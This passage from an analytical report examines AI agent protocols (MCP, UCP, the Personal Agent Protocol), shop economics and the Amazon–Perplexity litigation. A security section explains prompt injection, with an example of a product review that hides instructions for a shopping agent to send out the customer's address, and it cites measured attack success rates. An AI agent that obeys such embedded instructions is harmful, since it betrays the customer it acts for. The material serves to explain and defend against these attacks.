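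The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and adapt the specification, so Sierra and Meta can't stop others from using the published version. But the two companies still led its development at version 1.0, whereas the original sponsors of MCP, A2A and x402 have handed those protocols to foundations. A shop that dislikes a change could keep using the old version, though this would help little if Muse moved to the new one.

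The protocol also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose Atlas accepts $80 in store credit when the customer wanted her money back. Manzanita can show that she signed in and gave Atlas permission to arrange returns, and she can show that she asked for a refund. The mistake could be the fault of Atlas's maker, or it could have been caused by a vague sentence from the shop's agent. Unlike EDI partners, Atlas's maker and Manzanita have no contract with each other, so who pays would depend on the shop's terms, the agent maker's terms and consumer law.

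## Do the agent protocols meet the conditions that history suggests?

The agent protocols do well on openness and extensibility, which mattered less early on in the cases Thaler and Aboba studied. They do less well on net benefit, which the pair put first, because a shop can lose money by dealing with agents.

| Condition | MCP | UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol | Personal Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
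| Net benefit for each party | Mostly met | Met for small shops, doubtful for big marketplaces | The same for shops, easier for banks and airlines |
| Value to the first adopter | Met | Met only if a popular agent already takes part | Met for agent makers, partly for businesses |
| Open code and licence | Met | Met | Met |
| Open maintenance | Mostly met | Partly met | Not yet met |
| Extensibility | Met | Met | Met on paper, with early version trouble |
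| Mitigated threats | Not met | Partly met, for payments | Partly met, for permissions |

### What a shop gains and loses

A company that uses MCP to connect its staff's AI assistant to its own sales records does the work and gets the benefit. A software firm also gains if its customers use its product through Claude or ChatGPT, because they keep subscribing to it. These aligned interests probably explain part of MCP's lead over the other protocols.

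Shopping is different because the benefits are uneven. The customer saves time, the agent's maker has a more useful product and the payment company earns its fee. The shop gets a sale but may lose the advertising income, extra purchases and browsing data that the customer's visit used to bring. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues let AI models choose products in a simulated store. The models were consistently less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, and they often concentrated on a few products while ignoring others. Small changes to a product's description could also greatly increase its sales, so sellers may move their marketing money from adverts to text written for agents.

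Suppose a shop earns $10 on each order and another $3 from adverts and extra sales when the customer visits in person. If 100 customers want to use agents and the shop admits the agents, it earns $1,000. If it blocks them, it earns $13 from each customer who comes in person, so it does better as long as no more than 23 of the 100 go elsewhere (77 × $13 = $1,001). A little-known shop might lose 60 customers and earn only $520.

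This fits what the companies have done. Amazon, which made about $56 billion from advertising in 2024 and has many loyal customers, keeps agents out. Shopify earns mainly from its merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it profits from a sale whoever sent the customer, and it lets agents in. According to Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol*, the protocol also supports merchants' discounts and loyalty programmes. This support protects the terms of a sale, but it can't make an agent choose the merchant's shop.

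### Amazon against the shopping agents

Amazon has fought shopping agents in court and on its own site. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In March 2026 it won an injunction that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction.

Amazon had relied on American and Californian laws against hacking. Under the federal one, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges decided that the person using the assistant is the one who accesses Amazon, and that the assistant is only a tool. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the technical facts behind this:

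1. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out.

On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

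The ruling concerns only hacking laws. Amazon doesn't have to serve agents, and it can still set terms of service and block visitors who break them. Ten days after its last defeat, it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, sees the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

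On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the company's own servers contradicted. Amazon bases both the complaint and the Muse block on contract law, because customers have agreed to its conditions of use.

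Meta may have less protection from the August ruling than Perplexity has. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers do contact the shop. In the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to collect users' data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Muse looks more like that company's service than Comet does. Meta could argue that a person who rents a cloud computer is still the one using it, and no court has yet decided this question for an AI agent.

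A protocol could settle only some of Amazon's objections. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta says Muse can't see the passwords. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, customers could sign in on Amazon's own page and Amazon could decide which agents to admit, which would deal with most of this. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages, and no sign-in method would change that.

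Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon has not always respected that choice itself. Its Buy for Me feature orders from other retailers' websites, and in early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

### Value to the first adopter

A company that sets up an MCP server can use it with Claude or ChatGPT the same day, whatever other companies do. The first web servers also had this stand-alone benefit.

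The first shop to adopt a commerce protocol needs an agent that already has customers. Google could supply those customers for UCP, and OpenAI could do the same for the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Walmart's poor results inside ChatGPT show that a large audience isn't enough, because a protocol also has to do better than the web page it replaces.

Agent makers take almost no risk by adopting the Personal Agent Protocol. Muse looks for a company's discovery file and can use the ordinary website if there is none. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that an inspection of Muse's code found it can check out through ordinary web forms, Shopify or Stripe's Link. Mosaic similarly supported the older system alongside the newer one, opening Gopher menus as well as web pages.

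Businesses gain less from this arrangement, because Muse's users can often buy from shops that haven't adopted the protocol. Adopting it makes orders smoother and gives a business a say in what the agent may do. A bank may value that say highly, but a clothing shop may not.

### Free licences and who decides

None of these protocols has fees like Gopher's, and all three groups let anyone copy and adapt their specifications. But openness can't give either UCP or the Agentic Commerce Protocol an advantage over the other, because they have the same licence.

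A free licence also doesn't give anyone access to customers, since Shopify and Google still choose whom to let into their checkouts. Google's incentives aren't neutral either. *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* notes that UCP's open design complements Google's advertising business, and that Google is experimenting with showing adverts in chatbots.

MCP has the most open maintenance process of these protocols. Anyone can publicly propose a change, although a small group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. Ten companies run UCP, including retailers such as Etsy and Target, but no consumer group is involved in running it. OpenAI and Stripe still control the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Sierra and Meta still control the Personal Agent Protocol.

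This is a minor weakness for now, because Thaler and Aboba thought open maintenance mattered less at the start than open code. The weakness would matter more if a sponsor used a later version to favour its own agent.

### Room to grow

Extensibility is the condition the protocols meet most clearly, probably because their designers could learn from HTTP and email. UCP rejects a purchase if the agent and the shop have no version in common, which is safer than HTTP's rule of ignoring unknown instructions. According to Shopify's description of UCP, the same purchase can be made over ordinary web requests, MCP or A2A. If one of those fell out of use, shops could switch to another and keep their checkout rules.

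Optional features can also divide a protocol, as they did XMPP. The Personal Agent Protocol nearly divided within weeks, when some shops' files lagged behind version 1.0. Language models may reduce this problem. If a shop adds a field called `gift_note`, an older program would skip it, but a model could read the name and ask the customer what to write.

### Open servers, false names and hidden instructions

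MCP's current rules for signing in are sound, but many servers haven't followed them. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. All 119 that it checked by hand listed their tools without checking who was connecting. Some may have been public on purpose, and a server that lists its tools to anyone may still restrict their use. Astrix, another security company, examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers that year and found that 88% needed credentials. But 53% relied on long-lived keys, which a thief can use until somebody notices, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

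Impersonation is easy when a website trusts the name a program gives. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported in 2025 that 5.7% of requests naming a well-known AI crawler or assistant were false. Websites are getting better at detecting machines. TinyFish's *The structured surface* describes a June 2026 study that combined several technical signals and reached 0.993 accuracy at distinguishing people, scrapers, automation tools and six AI agents. Some of those agents also got past every anti-bot defence in the study. Such methods can show what kind of program is visiting, but identifying the customer it acts for requires signatures such as Web Bot Auth's, together with a sign-in.

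The hardest threat is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. An agent reads product reviews, emails and web pages while it works, and the model may mistake text in them for an order from its user. For example, a review could include an instruction for shopping agents to send the customer's address somewhere, which a person would find odd but an agent might follow.

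Several teams have measured how often this works:

- *A public competition.* Zou and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 of them, about 3%, got an agent to break its rules.
- *Repeated attempts.* In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later that year, tried each of its attacks 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.
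- *Tool descriptions.* *MCPTox* (2025) tested instructions hidden in the descriptions that MCP servers give to models. One model followed them 72.8% of the time, and more capable models were often easier to fool because they follow instructions better.
- *Improving defences.* Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, a newer model with better safeguards had reduced this to about 1%, against an attacker that could keep trying.

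These rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, and most of the models tested are now out of date. Even a 1% rate can matter. If a million agents each read one page with a hidden instruction, about 10,000 would obey it, and an attacker can choose pages that agents are sure to visit.

The protocols do more to limit the damage from an attack than to prevent it. If Atlas, the customer's agent in the jacket example, can only view orders, a malicious review might make it reveal her orders but can't make it return her jacket. AP2's signed approvals stop a shop from charging more than the customer agreed to. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) website describes similar measures for companies' own agents, including tokens with narrow permissions, approval by a person and repeated access checks. None of these measures helps if the agent is tricked into doing something its permissions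 allow. TinyFish adds that a website's operator may know that the customer authorised an agent but not whether the agent understood her.

Email spread widely without any check on senders, so weak security may not stop agent protocols from spreading either. But email's early users were mostly researchers with little to steal, while a personal agent may hold a saved payment card from its first day. AP2's documentation warns that unclear liability threatens the adoption of agent shopping. For now, companies often leave the risk with the customer. Shop, Shopify's shopping app, lets personal agents place orders but disclaims responsibility for how they follow instructions. If fraud grows, shops will probably admit only agents approved by a few large companies, much as mail servers came to trust large providers.

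### Do capable models still need a standard?

The historical comparison has a serious weakness. A 1982 mail server could do nothing with a message that broke the rules, whereas an AI model can read a page meant for people and work out what to do. Mastercard already advises merchants to test their ordinary websites with AI-controlled browsers. If agents can use every website, businesses have less reason to adopt a protocol.

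Two experiments show how much a machine interface helped AI agents. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated shops and gave agents the same tasks, from finding a product to checking out. One group browsed ordinary web pages (HTML), and another called the shops' tools through MCP. A third used NLWeb, a Microsoft project that lets a website answer questions in plain language. The last used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to search a copy of the shops' pages collected beforehand.

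| Averages over all tasks | Web pages | The three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Text processed per task, in tokens | About 241,000 | 47,000 to 140,000 |
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 50 to 62 seconds |

The machine interfaces improved accuracy a little and speed a lot. At $1 per million tokens, a task would cost about 24 cents through web pages and 5 cents through the cheapest alternative. The difference wouldn't matter to a customer buying a kettle, but an agent maker with 100 million tasks a month would save about $19 million a month. The shop has to build the interface, but the agent maker gets the saving.

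The best single result, an F1 score of 0.87, came from GPT-5 using the copied pages. An agent can search a copy of a shop's public pages without the shop adopting anything. But copied prices go out of date, and somebody still has to place the order with the real shop.

In *Beyond Browsing* (2024), Song and colleagues tested agents on copies of working websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Agents that clicked through pages completed 14.8% of the tasks. Agents that read the sites' API documentation and wrote code to call the APIs completed 29.2%, and agents that could do either completed 38.9%. The APIs followed no common agent protocol, so a documented interface was enough to nearly double the success rate. These figures come from 2024 and 2025 models, and today's models would do better on web pages and probably need the APIs less.

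Models that write code also make it cheaper to adopt a standard. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* describes add-ons for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that guide a business through setup in stages, with a tool to check the result. If coding agents cut the cost of adoption in the ten-firm example from 5 to 1, the critical mass falls from six firms to two, and a standard could spread much faster than email did.

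Coding agents also make a shared standard less valuable. In the earlier count of ten agents and 1,000 businesses, a shared protocol saved 8,990 pieces of work. If coding agents cut the cost of each piece to a tenth, the saving falls to the equivalent of 899 pieces at the old cost. Companies could then afford to support several protocols, or to connect without any, so they would have less reason to agree on one.

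Models can't replace the parts of a protocol that deal with permission. An agent that signs in with its user's password has access to her whole account, however capable it is, and the shop can't tell what she allowed. A model that reads requests better still can't tell whether one came from OpenAI or an impostor. Better models are therefore more likely to replace protocols that mainly standardize the format of a product search than those that handle identity, consent and payment.

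WebMCP, a proposal for web browsers, combines the two approaches. A web page can describe its own functions, such as "add to basket", to an agent in the user's browser, which calls them instead of looking for the right button. The page still works for people, so a site can add one function at a time and lose nothing if no agent uses it. TinyFish lists Expedia, Target and Etsy among the sites testing WebMCP and says that Chrome 149 includes a trial, while Firefox and Safari haven't committed to supporting it. WebMCP's great strength is incremental deployability, but a site's functions work only in browsers that support it.

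### One winner, several layers or private channels

One protocol could win because a few companies control so much of the market. When Shopify and Meta each turned on the Personal Agent Protocol, they brought in very many shops and users. With ten big agent makers and thousands of businesses, a few agent makers could decide which protocol wins, as in the earlier two-sided example. Competing projects have also given way quickly. IBM's protocol merged into A2A, and PACT's sponsor joined the Personal Agent Protocol's working group within days. At the IETF's July meeting, supporters of new standards warned of fragmentation without shared work, according to the minutes.

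The main objection is that companies don't have to choose a single protocol. Stripe, Shopify and Target each support more than one, and coding agents are making it cheaper to do so. The mergers so far have joined protocols with few users. The large sponsors of UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol compete for the same shoppers, so neither side has much reason to hand over its customers. MCP could still become the universal way to call tools, but other protocols would then handle purchases and permission.

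Several protocols could instead settle into layers, as IP, TCP and HTTP did. This seems the most likely outcome for the next few years because it needs the least change. An agent might prove who runs it with Web Bot Auth, get a customer's permission through the Personal Agent Protocol, buy through UCP and have the customer approve the payment with AP2. UCP already works with MCP, AP2 and Web Bot Auth.

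The layers will stay separate only if their owners don't expand into each other's work, but the Personal Agent Protocol has added commerce and plans payments, while UCP already handles account linking. Neely warns that the money collects around permissions, payments and customer data, and each sponsor would like to own the layer where that happens. Relying on several protocols also makes failure more likely. If a purchase needs five protocols and the shop and the agent have compatible versions of each 95% of the time, all five work together only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

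The largest platforms may keep private channels, as some already do. Amazon keeps other companies' agents out, and Walmart sells through its own app inside ChatGPT. Messaging services also stayed separate, and users mostly accepted this because they could install several free apps. Electronic orders are a closer precedent than messaging, since large retailers could make suppliers follow each retailer's own version of the common X12 format. Agents make private channels easier to run, because one model can learn each platform's interface without an industry agreement.

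Private channels depend on customers staying. In the earlier example, blocking agents pays until more than 23 of every 100 agent users go elsewhere. People who do their own shopping may stay with Amazon out of habit, but somebody who asks an agent for "a kettle by Friday" may not notice which shop sold it. If enough people shop that way, a platform that blocks agents will lose sales to shops that allow them.
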